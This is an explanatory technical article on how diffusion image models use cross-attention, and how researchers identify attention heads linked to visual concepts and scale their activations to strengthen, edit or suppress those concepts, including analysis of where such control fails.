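# Steering image generation by amplifying or suppressing selected cross-attention activations, and where such control fails

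## How a text prompt shapes an image through cross-attention

A text-to-image model is a neural network that generates a picture from a written description, called the prompt. For more control than the prompt's wording gives, people can retrain the model, which is slow and expensive, or change its intermediate values while it runs. They can do the latter in cross-attention, the step in which each region of the forming image draws information from the words of the prompt. Many attention heads carry out this step in parallel, and some respond more to one kind of visual concept, such as colour, material or nudity, than to others. Researchers look for the heads associated with a concept and scale their activations up or down during generation, hoping to strengthen, change or remove the concept without affecting the rest of the picture.

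### From noise to picture

Most text-to-image models work by diffusion. In training, random noise goes into real images in varying amounts, and the network learns to guess what noise went in. Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022), in *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control*, give the mixing rule as

x_t = √α_t · x_0 + √(1 − α_t) · w

where x_0 is the clean image, w is the noise, and α_t falls towards zero as the step number t rises. The training loss is the squared distance between w and the network's guess at it. To generate a picture, the model begins with pure noise, guesses the noise, takes part of it away and repeats. Park, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Attention Head Position Patterns Can Align with Human Visual Concepts*, ran the open model Stable Diffusion 1.4 for 50 such steps. Newer models often learn straight paths between noise and data instead, but they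 too move along them step by step. In either case a random seed fixes the starting noise, and Hertz and colleagues observed that the layout of the picture settles in the early steps.

Denoising raw pixels takes a lot of computation. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) estimated that generating 50,000 samples this way takes about five days on one high-end graphics processor. They instead trained an encoder that compresses an image into a much smaller grid of numbers, the latent, and ran the whole denoising process there. A decoder turns the finished latent back into pixels. They also added cross-attention layers to the denoising network, a U-Net, which shrinks the grid to coarser versions and then expands it again. Stable Diffusion uses this design, with cross-attention layers that work on grids 64, 32, 16 and 8 cells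 wide, according to *Attend-and-Excite* (Chefer, Alaluf and colleagues, 2023). An "image region" is one cell of such a grid, so at the coarsest level it spans an eighth of the picture's width.

### Tokens and guidance

A text encoder, which is a separate network, turns the prompt into vectors for the denoising network. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses the text half of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, and always feeds it 77 tokens. For the one-word prompt "white", Park and colleagues show a start marker, the token "white", and end markers in the remaining places, which makes one semantic token and 76 special ones. Other models fill the spare places with a dedicated padding token.

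*Padding Tone* (2025) tested whether padding affects the image by replacing either the words or the padding with vectors from an empty prompt, using 5,000 images for each model and condition. Stable Diffusion 2 and SDXL, a larger successor, did not use the padding. In FLUX, a newer model from Black Forest Labs, the padding held almost no information when it left the text encoder, but the denoising network later wrote information into it, and images made without padding often lacked key details. Even in SDXL, the main areas of the image attended to the end marker, as they did to the words. A method that changes only the semantic tokens therefore leaves other ways for the prompt to affect the image.

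At each step the network usually runs twice, once with the prompt and once without it. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, showed that one network can do both jobs if an empty "null" token stands in for the missing condition. The sampler then exaggerates the difference between the two guesses. In the form that appears in *Exploring validation metrics for offline model-based optimisation with diffusion models* (2022), the combined guess is

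ε = ε(empty) + w · [ε(prompt) − ε(empty)]

where w now stands for the guidance scale. At w = 1 this is just the guess with the prompt. Park and colleagues use 7.5, a setting at which any change confined to the prompted pass enters the combined guess multiplied by 7.5.

### One attention head, step by step

For the prompt "a fluffy red ball", a single head in a cross-attention layer uses three learned projections, which are matrices that turn one vector into another. The first gives every image region a query vector, and stacking these gives the matrix Q. The other two give every token a key vector and a value vector, stacked as K and V. Loosely, the query represents the information a region needs, the key represents what a token can be matched on, and the value represents the information the token contributes.

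The head compares each query with each key by a dot product and divides by √d, where d is the length of those vectors, to keep the scores from growing with d. The resulting scores are the attention logits. A softmax then turns each region's row of logits into positive weights that sum to one:

M = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)

Suppose there were only three tokens, and a region's scores were 2 for "red", 1 for "ball" and 0 for "fluffy". The weights would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. In the head's attention map M, the entry M_ij is how much region i draws from token j. On the 64 × 64 grid of Stable Diffusion 1.4, M has 4,096 rows and 77 columns. The column for "ball" shows roughly where the ball is.

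The head's output is MV, which gives each region an average of the tokens' value vectors, weighted by that region's row of M. All the heads in the layer do this in parallel, each with its own projections. The layer then concatenates their outputs and applies another learned projection to produce an update to the image features. Because this last projection is linear, the update is a sum of one contribution per head, and an experimenter can scale one contribution without changing the others in that layer. But the change also affects the computations in later layers and steps, so its effect on the finished picture is much harder to predict than its effect on the layer's update.

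An intervention can act on the logits or on the attention weights computed from them. Lowering the logit for "red" shifts some of its attention weight to the other tokens, because the row must still sum to one. Halving the weight after it has been computed leaves the other weights unchanged.

### Joint attention in diffusion transformers

Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SDXL separate self-attention, in which image regions take information from one another, from cross-attention, in which they take information from text vectors that stay the same throughout generation. Many newer models replace the U-Net with a diffusion transformer, a stack of attention blocks. Most of these use joint attention, which puts text and image tokens into one sequence where every token can attend to every other.

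A joint-attention head's map has four blocks: text attending to text, text to image, image to text, and image to image. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Concepts Lie Within?*, treat the image-to-text block as the equivalent of cross-attention because it is the main route by which the prompt influences the image. Shin, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Multimodal Diffusion Transformers for Enhanced Prompt-based Image Editing*, interpret the block in much the same way, but label it "T2I" where others write "I2T".

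| Model | Denoising network | Text encoder | How the image reads the text | Heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | U-Net, 860 million parameters | CLIP | separate cross-attention | 128 |
| SDXL | U-Net, 2.6 billion | two CLIP encoders | separate cross-attention | 1,300 |
| FLUX.1-dev | diffusion transformer, 11.9 billion | CLIP and T5 | joint attention | 1,368 |

The jump from 128 to 1,300 comes with a U-Net three times larger. *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023) attributes the U-Net's growth mainly to extra attention blocks and the second text encoder. The FLUX.1-dev figure is 57 blocks times 24 heads, and it is not quite comparable with the other two because each of those heads also handles attention among image regions.

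The equivalence with cross-attention is also loose. In a diffusion transformer, the softmax runs along the whole row, so a word's share of attention depends on the other parts of the image as well as the other words. When FLUX.1-dev makes a 512 × 512 image, each region spreads its attention over 1,024 image tokens and 512 text tokens, and Zhang and colleagues found that most heads' attention to any one word was close to zero. The text vectors also change as they attend to the image in every block, so the vector in the place of "red" may soon hold information from the image as well as the prompt.

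Some positions also draw a lot of attention regardless of their meaning. In *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) found one text position in FLUX.1-dev that ranked among the five strongest attention targets in about a third of the cases they examined. Disturbing such positions often had little effect on benchmark scores. A large attention weight is therefore evidence, but not proof, that a position matters for the picture.

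Qwen-Image, a diffusion transformer from Alibaba, encodes text with a language model that wraps the prompt in chat markers, and five of these template tokens stay in the sequence. In *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found that for the prompt "An apple", 23% of the image's attention went to the template and 2% to the words. With long prompts, the words together drew more attention than the template, though each template token still drew about seven times as much as each word. Their interventions indicated that the prompt's meaning enters the image in the first block, passes from the image to the template tokens in the second, and reaches deeper layers through those tokens. If that is right, turning down attention to a word in a late block of Qwen-Image may have little effect.

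### Prompt-to-Prompt

Hertz and colleagues introduced the idea of steering an image by editing its attention maps, and *Attention in Diffusion Model* (2025), a survey, describes their method as the pioneer of this kind of control. Working at Google with the company's Imagen model, they set out to address a frustrating problem, which was that changing one word of a prompt can produce a completely different picture even when the seed stays the same.

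Their solution was to run the old and new prompts side by side from the same noise. At each step they copied the attention maps M from the old run into the new one but kept the new prompt's values V. Each word in the new prompt therefore acts where the corresponding word in the old prompt acted, but supplies different content. A lemon cake became a pumpkin cake of the same shape in front of nearly the same background. Copying at every step could preserve too much of the original shape. When "bicycle" became "car" in the prompt, for example, the output was still a bicycle. So they stopped copying after a chosen step to let the shape change.

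Another technique in the paper, attention re-weighting, is closer to the methods that followed. It multiplies one token's column of the map by a number c between −2 and 2 and leaves the other columns unchanged. With the prompt "snowy mountain", this let the user adjust the amount of snow, which is hard to specify in words. The evidence consists of example images, and Hertz and colleagues acknowledged that the maps are coarse and that the method cannot move an object across the picture.

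They kept the maps of different heads separate but applied the same edit to all of them. Earlier methods typically changed whole cross-attention layers at once, and Park and colleagues say they set out to fill this gap. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, treating the heads separately gives 128 controls for a word, where reweighting the word gives one. This helps only if the heads respond to different things and someone can work out which head responds to what.

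### Scoring the results

Researchers judge these interventions partly by eye and partly with three automatic measures. The CLIP score is the similarity between CLIP's vectors for an image and a text. Park and colleagues mention reports that CLIP's text encoder treats a sentence partly as a bag of words. An image of a blue cube and a red ball might therefore score well against the prompt "a red cube and a blue ball".

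FID compares two sets of images by fitting a Gaussian distribution to the features of each set and measuring the distance between the two distributions. This approximation makes it less reliable on small samples, which is why the *Padding Tone* experiments used a different measure. FID also cannot show what happened to any single image. Zhang and colleagues compare a model's images with and without their safeguard, so their FID measures how much the output changed, and an image that improved would count against the method as much as one that got worse.

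LPIPS uses a neural network's internal features to measure the perceived difference between two paired images. Both wanted and unwanted changes raise the score. When Zhang and colleagues suppress one painter's style, they count a high LPIPS as success on prompts for that painter and a low LPIPS as success on prompts for other painters.

### Which models are open to this

All of these interventions need access to the network's internal values while it runs. A person who can only send prompts to a website cannot read Q and K or alter M, but the company that runs the model can, and so can anyone who has its weights. Most outsiders lack this access to FLUX 3.1 Image, which Black Forest Labs released on 3 December 2026. The company's *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (2026) says the model is available through an API, with licensed weights for companies that want to customise a model.

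Several image models do have open weights, however. Alibaba released Qwen-Image-2.1 in September 2026, according to gen-ai.news' *Alibaba's open-weight Qwen-Image-2.1 claims to beat closed models* (2026). A FLUX model with 5.6 billion parameters came out in October, and Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) compares it with Qwen-Image-2.1 (7 billion) and another open model, Krea 2 (12.9 billion). The Chinese company MiniMax released H3-Image in November, according to TechNode's *MiniMax releases H3-Image weights, says model can generate 4K images* (2026).

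Joint attention is the best-documented design among recent models. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (May 2026) describes a diffusion transformer that processes text and image in one stream and uses a vision-language model as the text encoder. Black Forest Labs' announcement of FLUX 3 Image Klein does not specify the attention design, so it is unclear how far head-level findings from FLUX.1-dev apply to the newer model.

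On 25 November 2026, the chip maker NVIDIA opened the weights of Nemotron-Labs-Image-30B-A3B for non-commercial research. According to 凤凰网科技's *英伟达开放新生图模型权重，完整框架部分评测超GPT Image 2* (2026), the model generates visual tokens autoregressively, each conditioned on the ones before, and a decoder then turns them into an image. Such a model still has attention heads but, unlike a diffusion model, has no denoising steps over which to scale them.

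## Finding the attention heads linked to a concept

Training sets an attention head's projections, so researchers have to measure which concepts the head responds to, for example whether it responds more to colour than to animals. Most of the scores they use are based on attention weights and differ mainly in what the researcher has to supply, such as a list of concepts, a word in the prompt or a pair of prompts.

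### Counting which concept wins at each head

Park and colleagues (ICLR 2025) built head relevance vectors (HRVs) for Stable Diffusion 1.4. Each HRV describes one concept and holds one number per attention head. With GPT-4o's help, they listed 34 visual concepts, from categories such as animals and furniture to properties such as colour, material and weather, and collected ten words for each. The words for material include "wood", "metal", "leather" and "ceramic".

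They then generated 2,100 images. For 1,000 of them the prompt was "A photo of a ..." followed by a class name from ImageNet, a standard image collection, and the other 1,100 prompts came from the website PromptHero. The concept words play no part in producing these images. Each picture forms as usual over 50 denoising steps, and at every step a side calculation at each head compares the forming picture with the words:

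1. Draw one word at random for each concept, which gives 34 words.
2. Encode each word with CLIP and apply the head's own key projection. Keep the semantic tokens and drop the start and end markers.
3. Compute the attention map from the head's current image queries to these keys, with the usual softmax. If a word has several tokens, average their columns.
4. Average each word's column over all image regions, leaving one number per concept.
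5. Give one point at this head to the concept with the largest number.

Here is one such update with invented numbers, for a head that sees only four image regions and three concepts:

| Image region | "white" (colour) | "wood" (material) | "dog" (animals) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.15 |

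Material gets the point, and colour, in second place, gets none. The actual procedure assigns 105,000 points per head (2,100 images times 50 steps), or about 13.4 million across all 128 heads.

The last step is to normalise the points. Suppose a model has four heads, and the concept "material" has 60, 30, 10 and 0 points at them. Dividing by the total of 100 and multiplying by the number of heads gives 2.4, 1.2, 0.4 and 0. Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 128 heads, so every HRV sums to 128 and its average entry is 1, which is also the rescaling factor that changes nothing. Normalisation removes the concept's total number of points. An entry of 3 means that the head accounts for three times an even share of that concept's points, but another concept may still have far more points at the same head.

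Park and colleagues used a winner-takes-all count, which discards the margin of victory, because attention logits differ widely in scale between heads. Their average size was 4.11 at one head in layer 15 and 0.51 at one in layer 16, a difference of about eight times. Softmax produces more uneven weights when the logits are larger. Logits of 4, 2 and 0 become weights of about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, while logits an eighth as large (0.5, 0.25 and 0) become 0.42, 0.33 and 0.25. The concepts rank in the same order in both cases, but adding up the raw weights would give the top concept about twice as much from the first head as from the second, whereas the count gives it one point from each.

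The count leaves out the start and end markers, which compete with the words for attention in ordinary generation. A head that would put nearly all its attention on an end marker therefore still contributes a full point in every round. As a result, an HRV reflects a head's relative attention to different words, but not how much of its total attention goes to words.

An HRV also depends on which other concepts are on the list, because a point given to one concept can't go to another. To see how much this matters, Park and colleagues added a 35th concept, tableware, and rebuilt all the vectors. When they plotted the old and new vectors side by side, the original 34 looked much the same. But tableware overlaps only partly with the existing concepts. A near-duplicate, such as "surface finish" next to "texture", would probably take more points away. They also built HRVs for the 1,300 heads of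 SDXL, but got no useful ranking for facial expressions.

### Measuring attention to a word in the prompt

HRVs take thousands of images to build and describe a model's general habits. Zhang and colleagues, whose work on FLUX.1-dev appeared at the computer-security conference CCS in 2026, wanted a score that they could read off while a particular image was forming. They therefore measured the attention that image regions pay to a word of the actual prompt. The sensitivity of head k to the token at position t is

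S_k(t) = (1/|Ω_k|) · Σ A_k[i, t], summed over the regions i in Ω_k

where A_k is the image-to-text block of the head's attention map, and Ω_k is the 5% of image regions that attend most to that token. For a 512 × 512 image in FLUX.1-dev, Ω_k holds about 51 regions.

The score averages only the top 5% of regions because most objects fill a small part of the picture. If the weight for "bird" is 0.2 in 51 regions and zero in the rest, the average over the whole picture is 0.01, while the average over the top 5% is 0.2. However, the score ignores how widely a head attends to a word, so a head that attends to "foggy" across the whole scene gets the same score as one that attends to it equally strongly in one corner.

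The attention head vector (AHV) for a token lists the sensitivity of each of the 1,368 heads to that token. To study these vectors, Zhang and colleagues combined 100 object classes from a small version of ImageNet with 15 prompt templates written by the language model Gemini, making 1,500 prompts. When they ranked the heads by sensitivity for each prompt, the top 5% (about 68 heads) accounted for 78.2% of the total sensitivity. In one example prompt, the heads most sensitive to "nude" were mostly between the 6th and the 27th of the model's 57 blocks.

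That concentration alone does not show that heads specialise, because the ranking is recomputed for every prompt and the same 68 heads could in principle lead for any noun. A classification test gives stronger evidence. It takes the AHV from a new prompt, finds the most similar AHV among labelled examples, and copies its label. With two thirds of the vectors as examples and one third for testing, this picked the right class out of 100 in 98.73% of cases on average, compared with 1% for guessing, so the pattern across heads clearly differs between classes.

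Every prompt for a class contains the class name, so the classifier may be recognising the word rather than how the object looks. A harder test would use synonyms, or one word in two senses.

Zhang and colleagues also compared 100 AHVs for nudity with a nudity prototype, which is the average of such vectors, and with prototypes for the 100 object classes. The nudity vectors were far closer to their own prototype, partly because the average included them.

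To filter out heads that respond to everything, the method subtracts each head's average sensitivity to the 100 harmless objects from its sensitivity to the risky concept. Suppose one head scores 0.30 for "nude" and averages 0.28 for the objects, while another scores 0.12 and averages 0.01. The first has the higher raw sensitivity, but the differences are 0.02 and 0.11, so the second is more likely to respond to nudity in particular. Because the reference set contains only objects, a head that responds to bare skin, or to people in general, could still pass this filter.

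Zhang and colleagues repeated the classification using only the 24 sensitivities from one block at a time. The best block, in the middle of the network, reached 90.2% accuracy on the 100 classes, which is striking for so few numbers, but several blocks fell below 60%. The full vector reached 99.6% in the same comparison, slightly more than the 98.73% above, and they do not explain the difference. They take the full vector's advantage over single blocks as evidence that different blocks hold complementary information. That may be right, but the full vector also has 1,368 numbers rather than 24, so a fairer comparison would use 24 heads drawn from across the network.

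### Comparing what a head puts out

A head can attend strongly to "red" and still add little to the image features if its value vector for "red" is small. Scores based on a head's output reflect both the attention weight and the value vector.

*HeadRouter* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) used such a score for editing images with joint-attention models. The paper defines eight kinds of edit, including changes of shape, colour, texture and style, and uses 500 pairs of prompts for each. The two prompts in a pair contain different words from the category being tested, along with words from other categories. Heads whose outputs respond most to the change count as sensitive to that category. A heat map shows different heads standing out for different categories, but the paper gives no figures for how concentrated the sensitivity is, so it can't be compared with the 78.2% from FLUX.

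As a check, they disabled the most sensitive heads during generation, which visibly changed the attribute in their example images. They reported that swapping those heads' outputs between two images transferred the attribute "to a certain degree".

Their definition of a pair requires the category word to change but does not require the other word to stay the same, so a colour pair might contrast a red cube with a blue ball. A head that responds to shape would then also respond differently to the two prompts. Averaging over 500 pairs should reduce this effect but may not remove it.

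For an actual edit, HeadRouter needs no category at all. The model runs once to reconstruct the source image and once to follow the new prompt. For each head h, the method computes the cosine similarity s_h between the two outputs, a number that is 1 when they point in the same direction, and converts it into a score from 0 to 1:

d_h = (s_max − s_h) / (s_max − s_min)

where s_max and s_min are the highest and lowest similarities among all the heads. If these are 0.95 and 0.60, a head with a similarity of 0.75 scores (0.95 − 0.75) / 0.35, or about 0.57. The scale is relative, so some head always scores 1, even if the new prompt has barely changed anything. And since the score registers every difference between the two runs, a head that has started to alter the background looks just as relevant as one that carries the requested change.

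### Searching by the effect on finished images

Another approach takes more computation and selects heads by their effect on the generated images instead of by internal measurements. *Fine-Grained Perturbation Guidance via Attention Head Selection* (Ahn, Kang and colleagues, 2025) describes such a search, called HeadHunter, and applies it mainly to Stable Diffusion 3, another joint-attention model. To test a head, HeadHunter replaces its attention map with an identity matrix, so that each position attends only to itself. This produces a worse noise prediction, and the sampler steers away from it, much as classifier-free guidance steers away from the prediction made without a prompt. An automatic measure then scores the resulting images. The search keeps the best few heads and tries each remaining head in combination with them.

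Steering with single heads produced recognisable effects, such as darker images, a blue tone or, for one head in layer 11, a consistent slant. Heads useful for a style were spread widely across layers, and no layer contained as much as 12% of them. Layers 16 and deeper contained 24.8% of the heads chosen for styles but only 2.9% of those chosen for general image quality.

The search also found heads that scores such as HRVs and AHVs could miss because they rate heads one at a time. One of these heads produced blurry, reddish images by itself but added a warm tone when Ahn and colleagues combined it with heads that kept the structure intact.

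The heads that HeadHunter selects do not necessarily process the prompt. The identity matrix disrupts everything a head does, including attention among image regions. Some selected heads still brought out their style when the prompt was empty, but in other cases the style faded without the words describing it.

| Score | What it needs | What it measures | Tried on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head relevance vector | a list of concepts, with words for each | how often a concept wins at the head | Stable Diffusion 1.4, SDXL |
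| Head sensitivity, attention head vector | a prompt token that names the concept | attention to that token in the top 5% of regions | FLUX.1-dev, Qwen-Image |
| HeadRouter's score | two prompts, or a source image and an edit prompt | change in the head's output | FLUX.1-dev |
| HeadHunter's search | an automatic measure of the wanted quality, and many trial images | effect on images of steering away from the disrupted head | Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.1-dev |

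These requirements limit where each score is useful. An HRV can be computed before there is a prompt, so it can rank heads for a concept the prompt never names, but it gives the same ranking for every word in a category, such as "red" and "blue" for colour. An AHV is specific to one token, so it can distinguish "red" from "blue", but only when the prompt contains a suitable word. HeadRouter handles edits outside any predefined category but needs a second run for comparison. HeadHunter has to generate images for every remaining head in every round, so it is practical only if users run the search once and reuse the results.

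### Whether the pattern changes during denoising

Park and colleagues concluded that a concept's ranking of attention heads holds throughout generation, which makes the ranking easier to use. They built a separate HRV for each of the 34 concepts at each of the 50 steps and plotted the 1,700 vectors with t-SNE, a technique that places similar vectors close together on a plane. The points formed clear groups by concept but did not separate by step.

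As further support, they averaged the vectors over all concepts to get one vector per step, and found that these 50 averages were almost identical. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because at every step each head is assigned exactly 2,100 points, one per image, however they are divided among the concepts. Before normalisation, the points therefore add up to the same total for every head at every step, whether or not that division has changed. The t-SNE plot is better evidence because it keeps the concepts separate.

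In FLUX.1-dev, the denoising step did affect accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues ran their classification test separately on the AHVs from each step, accuracy fell from nearly 100% at the first step to about 94% at the last. They suggest that the model interacts more with the text early on and refines visual detail later. They therefore built their reference vectors from only the steps between 1000 and 400 on the model's noise scale, which runs from 1000 (pure noise) to 0.

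The two findings are compatible because the tests measure different things. The FLUX test compares vectors from the same step, so it would give high accuracy at every step even if the pattern for "dog" changed completely between steps, as long as it still differed from the pattern for "cat". The t-SNE plot compares different steps, but only after pooling 2,100 images, which can hide a loss of clarity in any single image. Also, of the two models, only FLUX updates its text vectors as it runs. Using one ranking throughout seems reasonable for Stable Diffusion 1.4, but measuring early in generation is safer for FLUX.

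### Averaging only the relevant heads' maps

If HRVs pick out heads that respond to animals, the attention maps of those heads should follow an animal's outline more closely than other maps do. *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (Park, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 100 images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, made with the prompt "photo of a ..." for ten animals and ten seeds each. The standard method, DAAM, averages a word's attention maps over all heads and all steps. Park, Ko and colleagues averaged only the maps from the 30 heads with the highest HRV entries for animals.

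They turned an averaged map into an outline by keeping the regions above a threshold. They then compared this outline with one from Grounded-SAM, a separate segmentation model, by dividing the area the two outlines share by the total area they cover together. A score of 1 means a perfect match.

| Heads averaged | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.4 | Threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 128 (DAAM) | 0.7490 | 0.7540 | 0.6261 |
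| 20 most relevant | 0.7436 | 0.7001 | 0.5386 |
| 30 most relevant | 0.7698 | 0.7765 | 0.6785 |
| 40 most relevant | 0.7669 | 0.7412 | 0.6315 |
| 30 least relevant | 0.6654 | 0.6172 | 0.4649 |

Selecting 30 heads beat using all of them at every threshold, but by only about two points at the best threshold. Selecting 20 did worse than DAAM at every threshold, and selecting 40 did worse at a threshold of 0.4. Park and colleagues chose 30 using the same 100 images they tested on, so the advantage might shrink on new ones. The gap between the most and least relevant heads is much larger, about 16 points at a threshold of 0.4, and much harder to explain by tuning.

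Even that gap could arise either because the top 30 heads respond to animals or because they produce tidy maps for any object. Segmenting animals with the heads for furniture would help to decide between these explanations, but the test did not include that control. A single example in the same paper supports the first explanation. Given the prompt "A mouse and other office objects are on the desk", the model drew both a rodent and a computer mouse. For the word "mouse", the 30 heads most relevant to animals attended to the rodent, and the 30 most relevant to electronics attended to the device.

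Findings from other models help explain why averaging over heads can both hurt and help. *SACE* (2026), a paper on removing concepts from an autoregressive image model, reports a case where it hurts. Attention to the word "nude" reached about 0.8 in a few specialised heads but averaged only 0.045 over all 1,120. Averaging may help when heads attend to different parts of the same object, as *Seg4Diff* (2025) shows in maps from a diffusion transformer. If heads in Stable Diffusion divide up an animal in a similar way, a selection of 20 heads may miss some of its parts.

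Work on speech recognition also suggests that choosing too few heads is risky. *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models* (2025) found that attention averaged over all heads was closer than attention from single heads to an independent estimate of which parts of the input mattered. Even well-chosen averages reached a correlation of only 0.588 with that estimate, so attention leaves much of the model's behaviour unexplained.

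### Why a high score is not proof of control

HRVs, AHVs, HeadRouter's similarity score and the segmentation test all measure how a head's attention or output correlates with a concept. They don't show whether the concept would disappear without that head, because other heads may supply the same information or later layers may not use the head's output. Only HeadHunter scores heads by intervening on them, and it measures the effect of steering away from a disrupted head rather than the effect of turning the head's attention to a word up or down.

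Work on models that read images or text suggests that this distinction matters. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) found no clear correlation between how much a head attends to the image and how important it is for the answer. *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* (2026) treats attention to the right image region as insufficient evidence that a head is necessary, and tests candidate heads by masking them. In language models, *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) compared heads chosen for their causal effect on the output with heads whose activations represent a concept consistently across formats. The two groups were in similar layers, but their top 20 heads had almost no overlap.

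The most direct challenge to the idea that the heads with the most attention to the prompt's words determine the object comes from the image generator Qwen-Image. In a study of how meaning reaches the model's template tokens, Li and colleagues ranked its 1,440 heads by how much the image attends to the prompt's words through them. They ran the model on "An apple" and on "A banana", then copied the queries, keys and values of more and more heads from the banana run into the apple run. Copying the highest-ranked heads first did not produce a banana soonest, and the picture drifted towards the portrait of a person that the model draws when it has no prompt. When they started with the lowest-ranked heads, copying about 18% of the heads was enough to turn the apple into a banana.

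Li and colleagues found similar evidence in a pruning experiment. They switched off the 288 heads that attended most to the words during the last 80% of the denoising steps. The model's accuracy on GenEval, which tests whether images contain the requested objects, fell from 76.1 to 75.5. Switching off 288 random heads reduced it to 51.3.

This result does not carry over directly to HRVs or AHVs. The Qwen-Image ranking used attention to the whole prompt and did not look for heads that favor one concept over another. The fruit experiment used a distilled version of the model, trained to work in very few steps, and ran it for only one. The pruning was not applied to the early steps, when the object takes shape. Stable Diffusion 1.4 also does not route prompt information through template tokens as Qwen-Image does, so the heads that attend to a word are more likely to control its effect on the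 image. Park and colleagues tested whether they do by weakening the heads in order of relevance.

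## What scaling a head's attention does, and the tests that it controls the concept

A head that attends strongly to words for materials may not be what makes a bowl in the image look like copper. To test whether it is, experimenters keep the prompt and seed fixed, change how strongly the image attends to the words through that head, and check whether the bowl still looks like copper. They can change either the attention weights or the logits behind them. This choice affects how much attention the other words receive, and therefore what the test can show.

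### Scaling a weight after the softmax

For image region i, a head's output is the sum of the tokens' value vectors, each multiplied by its attention weight:

o_i = Σ_j M_ij · v_j

Multiplying the weight of one token j by a rescaling factor r changes one term of this sum and leaves the rest alone. The new output is

o_i + (r − 1) · M_ij · v_j

Setting r = 1 changes nothing, r = 0 removes the token's contribution, and r = 2 doubles it. At r = −2 the head subtracts twice the contribution instead of adding it once, so its output changes by three times the contribution.

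Because the change is proportional to M_ij, it is largest in the regions that attend most to the word. Scaling a head that hardly attends to the word has little effect, whatever the factor. The change passes into the layer's update in the same proportion. *Why Do Video Diffusion Models Violate Physics?* (2026) defines a head's share of that update as its "write" and tests heads by setting the whole write to zero at every denoising step. Setting one word's weight to zero removes less, because the head still writes what it takes from the other tokens.

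The table below compares the options for one head and one region, using invented numbers. The region's attention weights are 0.6 for "copper", 0.3 for "bowl" and 0.1 for an end marker. The last column shows one entry of the head's output. The corresponding entry in the value vector is 1 for "copper", 0 for "bowl" and 0.5 for the end marker, which may carry some of the prompt's meaning.

| Operation on "copper" | "copper" | "bowl" | End marker | Sum of weights | Output entry |
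|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| Weight × 2 | 1.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.60 | 1.25 |
| Weight × 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Logit lowered by ln 4 | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.18 | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| Weight × 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Logit lowered without limit | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| Weight × −2 | −1.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | −0.80 | −1.15 |

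After the multiplication, the weights no longer sum to one. Normally the output is a weighted average, so the entry in the last column must lie between 0 and 1, the smallest and largest of the three values. Factors of 2 and −2 push the entry outside that range, to numbers that softmax weights could not produce.

Dividing the weights by their new sum would restore the average, but with a negative factor this can strengthen a word that the factor was meant to weaken. In the last row the sum is −0.8, and dividing by it turns the weight on "copper" into +1.5.

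### Lowering the logit instead

Subtracting a number δ from a token's logit divides its exponential by e^δ, and the softmax then shares out the total again. With r = e^(−δ), the new weights are

- for token j: r · M_ij / (1 − M_ij + r · M_ij)
- for any other token k: M_ik / (1 − M_ij + r · M_ij)

Multiplying a weight by r after the softmax and then renormalising gives exactly the same result as adding ln r to its logit, so r = 0.25 corresponds to lowering the logit by ln 4, about 1.39. In the table, "copper" falls to 0.27 rather than 0.15, while "bowl" and the end marker rise in proportion to their original weights. No change to the logit corresponds to a negative r, because softmax weights are always positive.

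It matters who receives the freed weight. The end marker in the example also carries some copper, so the output entry falls only to 0.36, compared with 0.20 for plain multiplication. Masking the word completely leaves 0.13 rather than 0.05. In terms of the head's output, the change is

(r − 1) · M_ij · (v_j − o_i) / (1 + (r − 1) · M_ij)

When r is below 1, the output moves away from the word's value vector and towards the average of the other tokens. If those tokens have much the same meaning as the word, little changes.

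Lowering a word's logit has less effect in a head that already attends almost entirely to that word. At a weight of 0.99, lowering the logit by ln 4 still leaves 0.96, because the other tokens have so little weight to begin with, whereas multiplying the weight by 1/4 leaves 0.25. At a weight of 0.01, both operations give about 0.0025, and the other weights rise by less than 1%. Most heads in FLUX.1-dev give any particular word a similarly low weight, so the choice of operation matters mainly in the few heads and regions that attend to it strongly.

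At its default strength, Zhang and colleagues' safeguard for FLUX subtracts 50 times a token's risk score from that token's logit. A score of 0.028 lowers the logit by roughly ln 4, as in the example, and a score of 0.1 divides the logit's exponential by about 150. In joint attention, the weight removed from a token goes to image regions as well as to other words.

An experimenter can remove a token altogether by subtracting a very large number from its logit. Wu and Summa (2026), in *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, subtracted 10,000 from the logits of the most-attended positions in Stable Diffusion 3, which cut their weight in one middle layer from about 10% to under 0.001%. They also replaced the value vectors of those positions, for example with zeros. A zero value vector has the same effect on the output as r = 0 without renormalising. Both methods led to the same conclusion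 about alignment with the prompt, so the result is less likely to be due to the choice of masking method.

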